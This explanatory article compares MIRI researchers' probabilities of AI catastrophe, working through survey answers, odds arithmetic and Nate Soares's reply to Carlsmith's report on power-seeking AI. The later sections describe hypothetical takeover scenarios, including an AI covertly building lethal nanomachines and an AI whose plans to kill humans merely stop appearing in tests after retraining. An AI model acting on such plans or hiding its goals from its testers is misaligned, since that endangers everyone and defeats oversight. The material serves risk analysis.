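# Probabilities of AI catastrophe given by MIRI researchers, and how they compare

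## What MIRI is and what its probability figures measure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research and public outreach meant to keep artificial intelligence from wiping out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such an AI to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute turned to that problem, now known as AI alignment. By MIRI's own account, its leaders lost confidence in 2020 that anyone would solve alignment in time, and since 2023 they have put much of their effort into warning the public and governments. Nate Soares, the president, was a software engineer at Google before MIRI and, according to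 *Our Team*, an older MIRI staff page, is the main author of most of its mathematical research agenda. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rob Bensinger works on MIRI's communications.

MIRI's central claim concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at all kinds of intellectual work. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that if researchers build it using roughly the methods and knowledge they have now, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI reasons that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, meaning goals its developers or users did not intend (misalignment), and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could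 still avert the catastrophe. Bensinger and colleagues (2025) posted the same text on the discussion site LessWrong with Soares and Yudkowsky among the listed authors, so it is fair to read it as their shared position. However, "expected outcome" does not specify a probability, since someone could use the phrase at 60% or at 99%.

### Where "P(doom)" comes from

P(doom) is the usual label for a person's subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The earliest known use is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler, who was not an ally of MIRI, advised readers in a 2010 comment not to get their p(doom) from an organisation that wants donations to save the world. The term appeared again in late 2021, when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used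 it in one of the dialogues MIRI published that year.

It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risks. In September 2026 it reached people with no interest in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn over 110 million views, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had publicly backed it. Axios also described "doom" as a catch-all for everything from people using AI to make weapons to AI systems escaping human control.

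That looseness is the main complaint against the term. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that people use it for questions with very different answers and then talk past each other, and that giving a high number has become a way to signal membership among those worried about AI. Defenders reply that even a rough answer separates someone at 0.1% from someone at 50%, and that people's views on policy often follow from that difference. Both can be right, because a term can be clear enough to sort people roughly but too ambiguous for comparing one researcher's 77% with another's 95%.

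### Five things a figure has to specify

If a hypothetical forecaster, Ana, says her P(doom) is 40%, readers need to know five more things about that figure before they can compare it with anyone else's.

Ana's P(doom) depends partly on which event she means. She might mean that AI kills everyone, that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future whether or not people die out (AI takeover), or that an existential catastrophe of any kind occurs. If she gives 40% to extinction, 60% to takeover and 65% to any existential catastrophe, a listener could fairly call any of the three her P(doom). Real estimates also differ this much between events. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. The 46% figure has circulated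 online, wrongly, as his probability that AI kills everyone.

At its widest, "doom" can cover both the death of everyone and a world where everybody lives a very good life but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it might have had, as Nathan Barnard pointed out in *taboo p doom*. A commenter under King's essay imagined two people who give 90% and 5% but agree completely, since both think humans will very likely lose control and neither thinks AI will kill everyone. The definition matters less for people who see hardly any middle ground. *quick polls on agi doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the nickname "MIRI flashlights" for survey answers that put all the probability on extinction or bliss. Anyone who thinks that way will give nearly the same number for extinction as for existential catastrophe, but comparing that number with the estimate of someone who does expect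 something in between can be misleading.

Probability figures also depend on the time span. Ana's estimate is 40% by 2100, but it would be 5% for the next ten years. *List of p(doom) values*, a collection by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns that people often leave out the time span. King found people using spans from five years to two hundred, and one podcaster who apparently means any time in the future. In September 2026, Hubinger gave a figure that is better specified than most, an over 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade. Comparing it with an open-ended estimate of 50% shows very little about whether the two people disagree.

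A figure may also assume that something has already happened. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods by 2100, and an 80% chance that it kills everyone if they do. If she ignores other routes to extinction, the arithmetic is

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction, given that it is built) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Her conditional estimate is 80% and her unconditional estimate is 40%. They differ only because the technology might be delayed, halted or never built. Two people who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is can therefore give very different unconditional estimates if one of them doubts that today's language models lead to it. The sentence from *The Problem* is also conditional. It concerns extinction if superintelligence is built with roughly present methods, and gives neither a date nor the odds that anyone will build it.

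The probability of catastrophe also depends on what people do about the danger, though speakers seldom state this condition. Ana puts the risk of extinction at 10% if governments agree to stop the development of superintelligence, and at 50% if they don't. She gives such an agreement a probability of 25%, so her overall risk is again 40% (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50). A commenter under *stop talking about p doom*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's essay, objected that a single number hides this dependence and makes the risk look like a constant of nature. Yudkowsky also asks for "action-conditional doom" in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*.

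Assumptions about how the world will respond can even reverse what a figure appears to mean. A person may give a low P(doom) because the danger looks so obvious that governments will surely step in, yet be as afraid of unregulated superintelligence as someone who says 90%. High figures can also reflect different assumptions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, distinguishes people who think the world mostly can't prevent catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. The two groups may give identical numbers, but the number is mainly a forecast about politics only for the second group. One reader of *taboo p doom* noticed a related ambiguity in the phrase itself, which can mean the probability that a disaster will happen or the probability that it is already unavoidable.

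Ana's probability also depends on how much she defers to others. Her own reasoning, the inside view, leads her to 70%. She knows that many capable people find her reasons weak, so she gives their disagreement some weight and arrives at 40%, her all-things-considered view. Hinton has given figures of both kinds. Axios reported a 10%–20% chance of human extinction, while the book's website quotes Hinton as putting the risk at more than 50%. The higher figure is Hinton's independent impression, and the lower one allows for what other experts think. The difference matters most when somebody averages several people's estimates. If each person has already moved toward the others, the average counts the same opinions more than once, so inside views are the better input.

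Ana could truthfully have answered the question "What's your P(doom)?" with any of eight numbers from 5% to 80% without changing her mind about anything.

### Odds and log-odds

Even when two figures refer to the same thing, percentages near the top of the scale are a poor guide to how far apart they are, and odds are a better one. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p / (1 − p). Soares's worked estimate of 2021 came to 77%, which gives odds of 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base-10 logarithms, even odds have a value of zero, and each added unit multiplies the odds by ten.

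| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) | Chance that it does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 77% | about 3 to 1 | 0.52 | about 1 in 4 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1.28 | 1 in 20 |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 2.30 | 1 in 200 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 to 1 | 5.00 | 1 in 100,000 |

Probabilities of catastrophe of both 95% and 99.5% appear in interviews and press reports about MIRI's researchers. The two figures are only 4.5 percentage points apart, but the chance of survival is ten times smaller at 99.5% (0.5%) than at 95% (5%).

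Odds are useful here because evidence multiplies them. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before, times the ratio of how probable the evidence is if the event is coming to how probable it is if it isn't. Moving from 19 to 1 (95%) to 199 to 1 (99.5%) takes evidence with a ratio of about 10.5, which would move someone who started at 50% to 91%. Moving from 77% to 95% is a smaller step on this scale, even though it covers 18 points, because it takes a ratio of less than 6. Over two hundred separate predictions, a well-calibrated forecaster will get about ten wrong at 95% confidence and about one wrong at 99.5%. An error rate of one in two hundred is a lot to claim for a technology that nobody has built yet, with no earlier cases to count.

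Beyond that, the demands become absurd, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. In a video, Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. On their book's website, they deny this and call that figure "an insane degree of confidence". The odds at 99.999% are about 500 times those at 99.5%, though the two probabilities are only half a percentage point apart.

Log-odds also give a sense of how imprecise these numbers are. A sceptical reader of King's essay argued that a guess accurate only to within a factor of ten could mean anything from 0% to 100%. Another reader answered that the factor should apply on a multiplicative scale, where an error band around 10% runs from roughly 1% to 50%. Suppose a researcher says 95% and admits to being off by a factor of ten either way. Dividing the odds of 19 to 1 by ten gives 1.9 to 1, or 66%, and multiplying them by ten gives 190 to 1, or 99.48%. That band includes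 77% and almost reaches 99.5%. Yudkowsky calls such numbers "pretty rough log-odds", so some of the spread among MIRI's figures may be noise.

Log-odds measure how much evidence a claim needs, but they aren't the right scale for every purpose. A government deciding whether to allow superintelligence cares about the probability itself, and should make the same decision at 95% as at 99.5%. The same is true of much lower figures. According to the book's website, a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

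### Whose figures count as MIRI's

MIRI is small, and "MIRI researcher" is a loose description. MIRI's *Team*, the staff page as it stood in spring 2026, lists 26 people in leadership and staff roles, eight of whom have "research" or "researcher" in their titles. Four of those eight, including Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, work on technical governance, which at MIRI includes designing an "off switch" for AI development and drafting an international agreement against building superintelligence too early. The people whose probabilities are most widely quoted have other titles. Soares is president, as Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) confirmed in late October, Yudkowsky is "co-founder", and Bensinger is listed under communications. Their figures still count as MIRI's because they are on its current staff and help to state its position.

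Former staff and advisers are a separate group, and their figures need to be labeled that way. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and former research adviser to MIRI, gives a P(doom) of 99.9% or higher. Counting this as a MIRI figure raises the top of MIRI's range, even though he does not work there.

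## What MIRI researchers answered in surveys

Rob Bensinger's May 2021 survey appears to be the only one that reported MIRI's staff as a separate group. It grew out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion under the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Bensinger complained there that effective altruists had a record of "low-balling" the probability of AI risk in public. To find out what people in the field really thought, he asked roughly 117 of them for two numbers each.

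For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) surveyed about 117 people, of whom 44 (roughly 38%) replied. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, the AI company DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy passed the survey on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI questions. The figure of 117 is approximate, partly because the OpenAI contact posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and then guessed how many members worked on those questions.

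Twenty-seven respondents chose to name their employer. Bensinger later published every answer with employers but without names, so readers can see what each MIRI respondent said.

### The two questions

Both questions were about how likely the future is to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The possible cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first (Q1) and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended in the second (Q2).

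Q1 is harder to interpret because it compares our world with an imaginary one. Bensinger asked respondents to picture a world identical to ours, except that ten thousand top researchers, emulated on computers, spend 200 subjective years on AI safety well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Q1 is the probability that our future turns out drastically worse than that world's, so it measures the risk that a huge research effort could have prevented.

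Q2 covers damage from misalignment whether or not research could have prevented it. Someone who thinks misaligned AI will probably ruin the future and that even 200 years of research wouldn't help should give a low answer to Q1 and a high one to Q2. One unaffiliated respondent gave a higher answer to Q1 (73%) than to Q2 (70%), explaining that some AI dangers other than misalignment also have technical solutions.

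Q2 is the closer of the two to what people usually mean by P(doom), but it differs from many P(doom) figures. It covers existential catastrophe and not only extinction, has no deadline, and leaves out deliberate misuse. It is also not conditional on anyone building AGI, though this probably made little difference to most respondents' answers. An OpenAI employee who answered about 2% to both questions put the probability that humans build AGI at 94%.

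One reader suspected that the people with very high answers had misread the questions as asking for the probability of a ruined future assuming misalignment. Another replied that at least one person in the field really did put the probability that high on the questions as written. Bensinger also didn't ask whether answers reflected people's inside views or their all-things-considered views. A forum commenter, surprised by how widely the answers varied, suggested that future surveys ask for both and expected the all-things-considered answers to vary less.

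### The five MIRI answers

Across 43 respondents, excluding one who gave ranges, the mean was about 30% on Q1 and 40% on Q2, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Bensinger gave the MIRI results in a comment on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), a post that invited readers to guess the results before publication. Of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey, five replied and named MIRI as their employer. Their answers had a mean of 70% and a median of 80% on Q1, and a mean of 80% and a median of 70% on Q2.

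The 22 people who named a different employer had a mean answer of 18.7% on Q1 and 27.8% on Q2, and their median on Q2 was 26%. Bensinger gave their Q1 median as 10%, but the median of the published answers is 12.5%, halfway between the two middle answers of 10% and 15%.

The MIRI mean and median are enough to work out roughly how the five people answered Q2. Five answers with a mean of 80% add up to 400 percentage points. The median is 70%, so the lowest three add up to at most 210, which leaves at least 190 for the top two, an average of at least 95%. The top two can't add up to more than 200, so the bottom two must add up to at least 130. Neither of those is above 70%, so neither can be below 60%. If Bensinger rounded the mean and median to whole percentages, the top two average at least 93% and the lowest answer is at least 56.5%.

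By the same reasoning, the two lowest answers to Q1 average at most 55%. The means and medians alone therefore show that not all of MIRI's researchers gave figures above 90%.

The individual answers fit these limits, and reproduce all four of Bensinger's MIRI averages exactly:

| Q1 | Q2 | What the respondent added |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 98% | No comment |
| 98% | 96% | Q2 might be about 85% on a narrower reading of "unintended" |
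| 80% | 70% | A lot depends on what "wanted/intended" means |
| 50% | 70% | Q1 assumes "much better" alignment research, not an ideal effort |
| 26% | 66% | Research might succeed and still not be enough |

Two of the five were nearly certain of catastrophe, giving it probabilities of 98% and 96% on Q2. The other three gave between 66% and 70% on the same question, which left around ten times as much chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

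The respondent who answered 98% on Q1 and 96% on Q2 commented that whoever deploys the AI might well take an attitude of "lol we don't care whatevs", which would make it debatable whether the result was unintended. The respondent counted such cases as unintended because some part of the deployers' minds would still have expected something other than instant death. Excluding them would have lowered the respondent's Q2 answer to about 85% and MIRI's mean on Q2 to 78%. The respondent put Q2 slightly below Q1 because of a remote possibility that somebody deliberately salvages a small amount of value, orders of magnitude less than full alignment would bring. In that case the AI would be doing what its deployers intended, but the future would still be drastically worse than it could have been.

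The respondent who answered 80% and 70% asked whether "wanted/intended" refers to the deployers' present values or to the values they would hold after reflection. The same future could easily be a success on the first reading and a failure on the second.

The person who gave the lowest number in the table, 26% for Q1, also thought misalignment had a 66% chance of ruining the future. Q1 counts only the losses that more research would have averted, and this person listed three reasons why research might not prevent such a loss. Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever builds the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always make an AI less capable, so that competition favours the misaligned ones. Or the problem might have no solution. All three reasons are pessimistic but lower the answer to Q1, so the 26% is not a sign of optimism.

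MIRI's respondents disagreed more about whether research could prevent a catastrophe (Q1), with answers from 26% to 98%, than about whether misalignment would ruin the future (Q2), with answers from 66% to 98%. The 80% on Q2 is a better single MIRI figure from this survey than the 70% on Q1.

That average depends on the method. Averaging log-odds instead of percentages gives more weight to near-certain answers and raises the MIRI figure to 81% on Q1 and 87% on Q2.

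### How MIRI compared with the other groups

All five MIRI answers to Q2 were higher than any from people who named a different employer. The lowest MIRI answer was 66%, and the highest elsewhere was 63%, from someone at CHAI or UC Berkeley. On Q1 the groups overlapped, since three people at other organisations gave higher answers than MIRI's 26%.

People outside MIRI also gave high answers. Among the respondents who named no employer, five gave at least 70% on Q2, and two of those gave 92% and 95%.

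Two readers had guessed the MIRI results in advance. Michael Aird, who kept a public database of existential-risk estimates, expected people at MIRI to average about 50% for total existential risk from AI and 40% on Q1. Aird expected about 7% on Q1 from everyone else. Another reader guessed a pair of means for each organisation. The table compares those guesses with the results. It omits DeepMind because nobody named it.

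| Organisation | Respondents | Q1 guess | Q1 mean | Q2 guess | Q2 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |
| FHI | 10 | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |

All ten guesses were too low. The second reader admitted being "systematically wrong" and attributed this to relative optimism about the risk. The guesses for MIRI were among the furthest off in percentage points. In odds, however, the largest error on Q2 was for Open Philanthropy, where the true odds were about six times the guess, compared with less than three times for MIRI.

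The guesses also give a little evidence about MIRI's reputation. In May 2021, two people who followed the subject closely enough to make detailed predictions expected MIRI's average to be around 50% or 60%. They knew that MIRI was the most pessimistic group but underestimated how pessimistic it was. People who believe that everyone at MIRI gives a probability above 90% overestimate its pessimism.

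### How much five answers can show

With a sample of only five people, one answer can change the average a lot. MIRI's mean on Q1 would have been 81% without the respondent who answered 26%, and 63% without the one who answered 98%. The Q2 mean is steadier, staying between about 76% and 84% whichever person is left out.

A bigger problem is that the twelve other people at MIRI who received the survey either didn't reply or replied without naming an employer. The whole team's mean on Q2 would have been 91% if all twelve had answered 95%, and 59% if they had all answered 50%. The data don't rule out either case, although the views of the five known respondents make both look unlikely.

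Respondents didn't have to state their affiliation, which adds to the uncertainty. If the two people who answered 92% and 95% on Q2 without stating one both worked at MIRI, the MIRI mean would rise only from 80% to 84%, but the median would jump from 70% to 92%. The answers are split between a high and a low group, so the median depends on which group is larger. The 70% median therefore can't support strong conclusions. In all of these cases, though, at least three of the 17 MIRI researchers on the list answered 70% or less on Q2.

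Bensinger worked at MIRI, was known to put a high probability on AI risk, and warned that this might have affected the answers. MIRI staff might have been more likely to reply to a colleague. Bensinger checked this and found that they made up about 15% of the people who received the survey and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, but one fewer MIRI reply would have removed the difference. People might also have adjusted their answers to suit Bensinger. Bensinger deleted the names only before publication, so respondents couldn't be sure that Bensinger wouldn't see who gave which answer. But a MIRI researcher who wanted to please a pessimistic colleague is unlikely to have answered 26% to Q1.

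A forum commenter asked how much of the future's value has to disappear before the loss counts as "drastically less", the survey's phrase. Bensinger answered that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would qualify. Others objected that the philosopher Toby Ord's widely used definition of existential catastrophe requires that most of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain. Bensinger conceded that 10% was a nonstandard threshold, and that it was perhaps good that the survey hadn't mentioned it.

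The vagueness probably affected other respondents more than MIRI's. A person who answered 20% to both questions complained that the phrase could cover both a future far better than the present and the destruction of the world, and tried to give an answer between the two readings. Bensinger left the threshold open because, in his view, it hardly matters to someone who thinks a failure with AGI almost always destroys 98% or more of the future's value. MIRI's leaders believe something close to that. If the phrase distorts the comparison, it most likely raises the other groups' answers, so the gap between them and MIRI on extinction alone could be wider than the one in the survey.

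All five MIRI respondents said they had done a lot of technical safety research, and one had also worked on governance or strategy. So the survey covers part of MIRI's research team in 2021, before the institute turned to outreach and policy.

### Why the answers were higher than earlier estimates

Aird was puzzled by the overall results. The new averages were roughly the fourth highest when compared with about 15 earlier estimates in the database, even though many of those estimates came from people at the same organisations. Aird thought a survey of 44 people should have come out nearer the middle.

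Bensinger's main explanation was that optimists are more likely to publish a number. Someone who calls a risk unlikely but still worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. People with high estimates may also worry about causing a panic or being accused of it. In support, another commenter noticed afterward that they had unintentionally given unusually low numbers in two conversations with people who might find high ones off-putting. The same commenter had felt odd entering 65% in an earlier survey, expecting reputable colleagues to say 10%.

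Aird reasonably replied that if people hide high estimates only in public, anonymous surveys should produce high numbers. Three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower numbers than Bensinger's.

The closest comparison among them was *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), which received replies from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers questioned in August 2020. Its main purpose was to find out which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers thought most likely, but it also included a question about the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. One of the organisers reported a mean of 23% and a median of 10% in the forum discussion. These figures were strange because they were much lower than those for Bensinger's Q2, when they should have been higher, since the question also covered misuse and wars made worse by AI.

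The larger share of MIRI respondents in Bensinger's survey does not fully explain why its estimates were higher than those in the 2020 survey. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Removing those five lowers Bensinger's overall mean on Q2 only from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%. The 22 people who named other employers also had a higher mean and a much higher median than the 2020 sample.

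Bensinger thought that differences between the other groups mattered more. The 2020 survey did not go to OpenAI or DeepMind, but went to several smaller organisations where advanced AI was not always the main concern. He also pointed to the answer format. His survey had left a blank for people to fill in, while Clarke and colleagues had offered a list of 33 probabilities starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%, which may have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal. Because the low options came first, Bensinger had to scroll through three pages on his screen to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order had much effect.

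Nobody tested the two formats against each other on similar people, so the size of any anchoring effect is unknown, though it plausibly explains part of the difference. The list had a more definite drawback for MIRI. Its two most pessimistic respondents in 2021 gave 96% and 98%, but the list would have made them choose between 95% and complete certainty, even though it offered finely spaced options for low probabilities, down to one in a million.

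Bensinger also suggested that people who had followed the forum argument may have anchored on its high numbers, which would work in the opposite direction. The organiser of the 2020 survey settled on a combination of this anchoring, random noise and the different wording as the explanation, and the evidence probably doesn't support anything more specific.

### Bensinger's chart of 2023

Bensinger described the 2021 survey as a one-off, and no later survey seems to have published MIRI's answers as a group. In December 2023, he posted *AI Views Snapshots*, a blank chart for people to fill in and share, because he thought arguments on Twitter had become about which tribe a person belonged to and needed more concrete claims and probabilities.

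The chart lists several statements, and people assign a probability to each instead of giving a single P(doom). Several concern "STEM+ AI", roughly AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People estimate how likely it is to exist by 2035 and by 2100, how likely AIs are to be *able* to disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, and how likely they are to do it. Other statements are about whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time, whether governments will be reasonable, and whether never building such AI would be a huge tragedy.

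The chart separates the chance that anyone builds AI able to disempower humanity from a person's estimate of whether such AI would do so. The 2021 questions had combined the two, so readers couldn't tell which one they disagreed with. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, filled in the chart and expected AIs to be able to disempower humanity but not to do so. A single figure would have hidden Tang's expectation that AIs would have this ability. The wording still caused confusion, and one reader asked whether a benevolent AI that takes over and creates a decent world has "disempowered" anyone.

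Bensinger had made a chart before this one. *a richly interactive agi alignment chart* mentions earlier charts by Bensinger and Michaël Trazzi that placed people by when they expected AGI and how safe they thought it would be. The interactive version positioned some people by its maker's own "crude guestimates", so being on it is not evidence that a person ever gave a number.

Bensinger filled in the 2023 chart himself. One reader took his answers to mean that technical research was about 90% likely to be less useful than policy work for preventing AI catastrophes, and found this worrying from someone at an organisation known for technical research. The figure is not a probability of doom, but it is consistent with the reasoning of the MIRI respondent who answered 26% and 66% in 2021 and feared that a solution to alignment would be of little use if the people building AI didn't apply it.

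## Nate Soares's estimate in reply to Joe Carlsmith's risk report

Soares put a number on each step of the argument for catastrophe in response to the report that also prompted Bensinger's survey, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which asked Soares and about a dozen others to review the draft. He estimated the probability that by 2070 misaligned AI systems will permanently take power from humanity, causing an existential catastrophe. He left out deliberate misuse and any misalignment that doesn't involve seeking power. People could survive such a catastrophe, so his figure is closer to a probability of AI takeover than of extinction.

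### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities (they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy), plan in pursuit of objectives, and are strategically aware, meaning they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true.

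| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
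| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, but was much less sure that this was true of one that merely behaves well in the situations it encounters. He also thought that regulation, liability and fear would discourage people from deploying doubtful systems. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than humans losing control.

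Carlsmith called the resulting 5% unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he left the six numbers unchanged.

Soares answered a three-premise version of the argument, which Carlsmith included in an appendix and labelled "shorter negative". This version keeps the premise about timing and compresses the other five into two. Carlsmith gave the three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, again roughly 5%.

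### How Soares got 77%

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%. He thought the true figure was far higher, and gave these numbers of his own:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
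| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

On a logarithmic scale, the third premise accounts for a little over half of the gap between the two estimates, the second for about a third, and the first, timing, for a tenth. If Carlsmith had used Soares's 95% for the third premise and changed nothing else, his total would have risen from 4.6% to 22%. Using only Soares's figure for the second would have raised it to 12%, and using only his figure for the first would have raised it to 6%.

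Timing accounts for little of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith, but how the rest divides between the second and third premises is less certain. Soares replaced Carlsmith's definition of an APS system with AI that can think deeply enough to reach "the Scary Stuff", such as nanotechnology. He noted that this change might move some of the disagreement from the third premise to the second.

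The first premise matters more for comparing the 77% with other MIRI figures. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, Soares's probability of catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The 77% also counts the chance that they don't, which makes up 15 of the 23 points he left for avoiding catastrophe by 2070. So much of the difference between "77%" and "over 90%" comes from whether the speaker assumes the technology will arrive in time, and Soares could have used either number in 2021 without contradicting himself.

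In the discussion under Carlsmith's draft, Bensinger also gave a conditional probability of over 95% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The conditions were that the first AI systems to match top human thinkers in at least two unrelated hard sciences are about as opaque as the language models of 2020, and that nothing has upended the world order before then. He thought both conditions were likely, but had no unconditional number that felt as stable.

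Soares's 90% applies only to AI that arrives by 2070. When Carlsmith asked about later dates, Soares replied that he would give humanity much better odds, but he didn't say how much better. If, for illustration, he put the risk at 50% for AI that arrives after 2070, and if somebody builds it eventually, his probability of catastrophe at any date would be 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50, or 84%.

Soares thought that 77% was "a bit too low". He had left out catastrophes that don't quite fit the three premises, such as someone unintentionally deploying a misaligned system that nobody found attractive to deploy. He also suspected that he had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a probability. To check, he predicted that his probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises would multiply to less than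 77%, then quickly chose them to the nearest five points: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Their product was 69%.

The check shows how rough the estimate is. Soares got 69% or 77% depending on how he divided the same argument, and the six-premise version puts his conditional figure at 81% instead of 90%. He believed a higher number but never gave it. The summary in Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists Soares at "over 77%", which is more accurate than 77%.

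### Why Soares and Carlsmith disagreed

Carlsmith's replies appear alongside Soares's comments, so readers can follow the disagreement point by point.

On timing, Soares argued that people used to name specific things AI couldn't do, such as recognising images or playing Go, and that AI had since done nearly all of them. By 2021, he thought, sceptics could point only to intangibles. He wouldn't have been shocked to learn that some group was close to AGI, and summed up his attitude as "wanna bet?" Carlsmith was open to a bet, and compared AI with brain emulation, where researchers may still be less than halfway to the goal after fifty years of impressive neuroscience.

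Soares's case on the other two premises starts from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever has it can overpower everyone else. His example was an AI that designs tiny machines which spread undetected into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He thought the only scarce ingredient was high-quality thinking, since cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins to order, and anyone with an internet connection can earn money anonymously and hire people to do laboratory work. Carlsmith found such scenarios harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Takeover would look less easy if an AI had to win by persuasion, business or seizing ordinary weapons.

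They also disagreed about how suddenly this kind of power would arrive. According to Soares, an AI that gets 90% of the way to understanding its nanomachines doesn't get 90% of their effect. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and took years to reach the range needed to cross the Atlantic. He was more impressed by Soares's comparison between trained software engineers, who can achieve things in 100,000 hours of work, and six-year-olds, who can't achieve them in a million. One reader objected that you could use 200,000 of the million hours to let a six-year-old grow up and train as an engineer, leaving 800,000.

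Soares's claim about the difficulty of alignment was weaker than his 95% might suggest. He thought alignment only had to take longer than the interval between the first team getting a capable enough system and someone deploying one, not that it had to be harder than every technical problem people have ever solved. He compared hoping that alignment turns out to be easy to hoping that new code has no bugs. He also pointed out that humans invented condoms even though natural selection had trained them very hard for reproduction.

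Carlsmith questioned the idea of one short interval. He expected years of work on systems advanced enough to reveal the real problems, with limited deployments along the way and help from weaker AI. He thought evolution was poor evidence about what happens when someone intelligently tries to prevent the wrong goals from forming. He also gave some probability to hypotheses as simple as "maybe they just do what you train them to do".

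The argument depends heavily on how competently people will behave. Soares expected the final stretch to resemble *Catch-22* more than *Saving Private Ryan*. In one of his scenarios, developers catch an AI drawing up plans to kill all humans, and retrain it until the plans no longer show up in their tests. In another, a team knows its system is unsafe but deploys it anyway, because a foreign state has stolen a copy and is using it even more recklessly. Carlsmith found the theft easy to imagine, but thought a literal plan to kill everyone would cause much more alarm than Soares expected.

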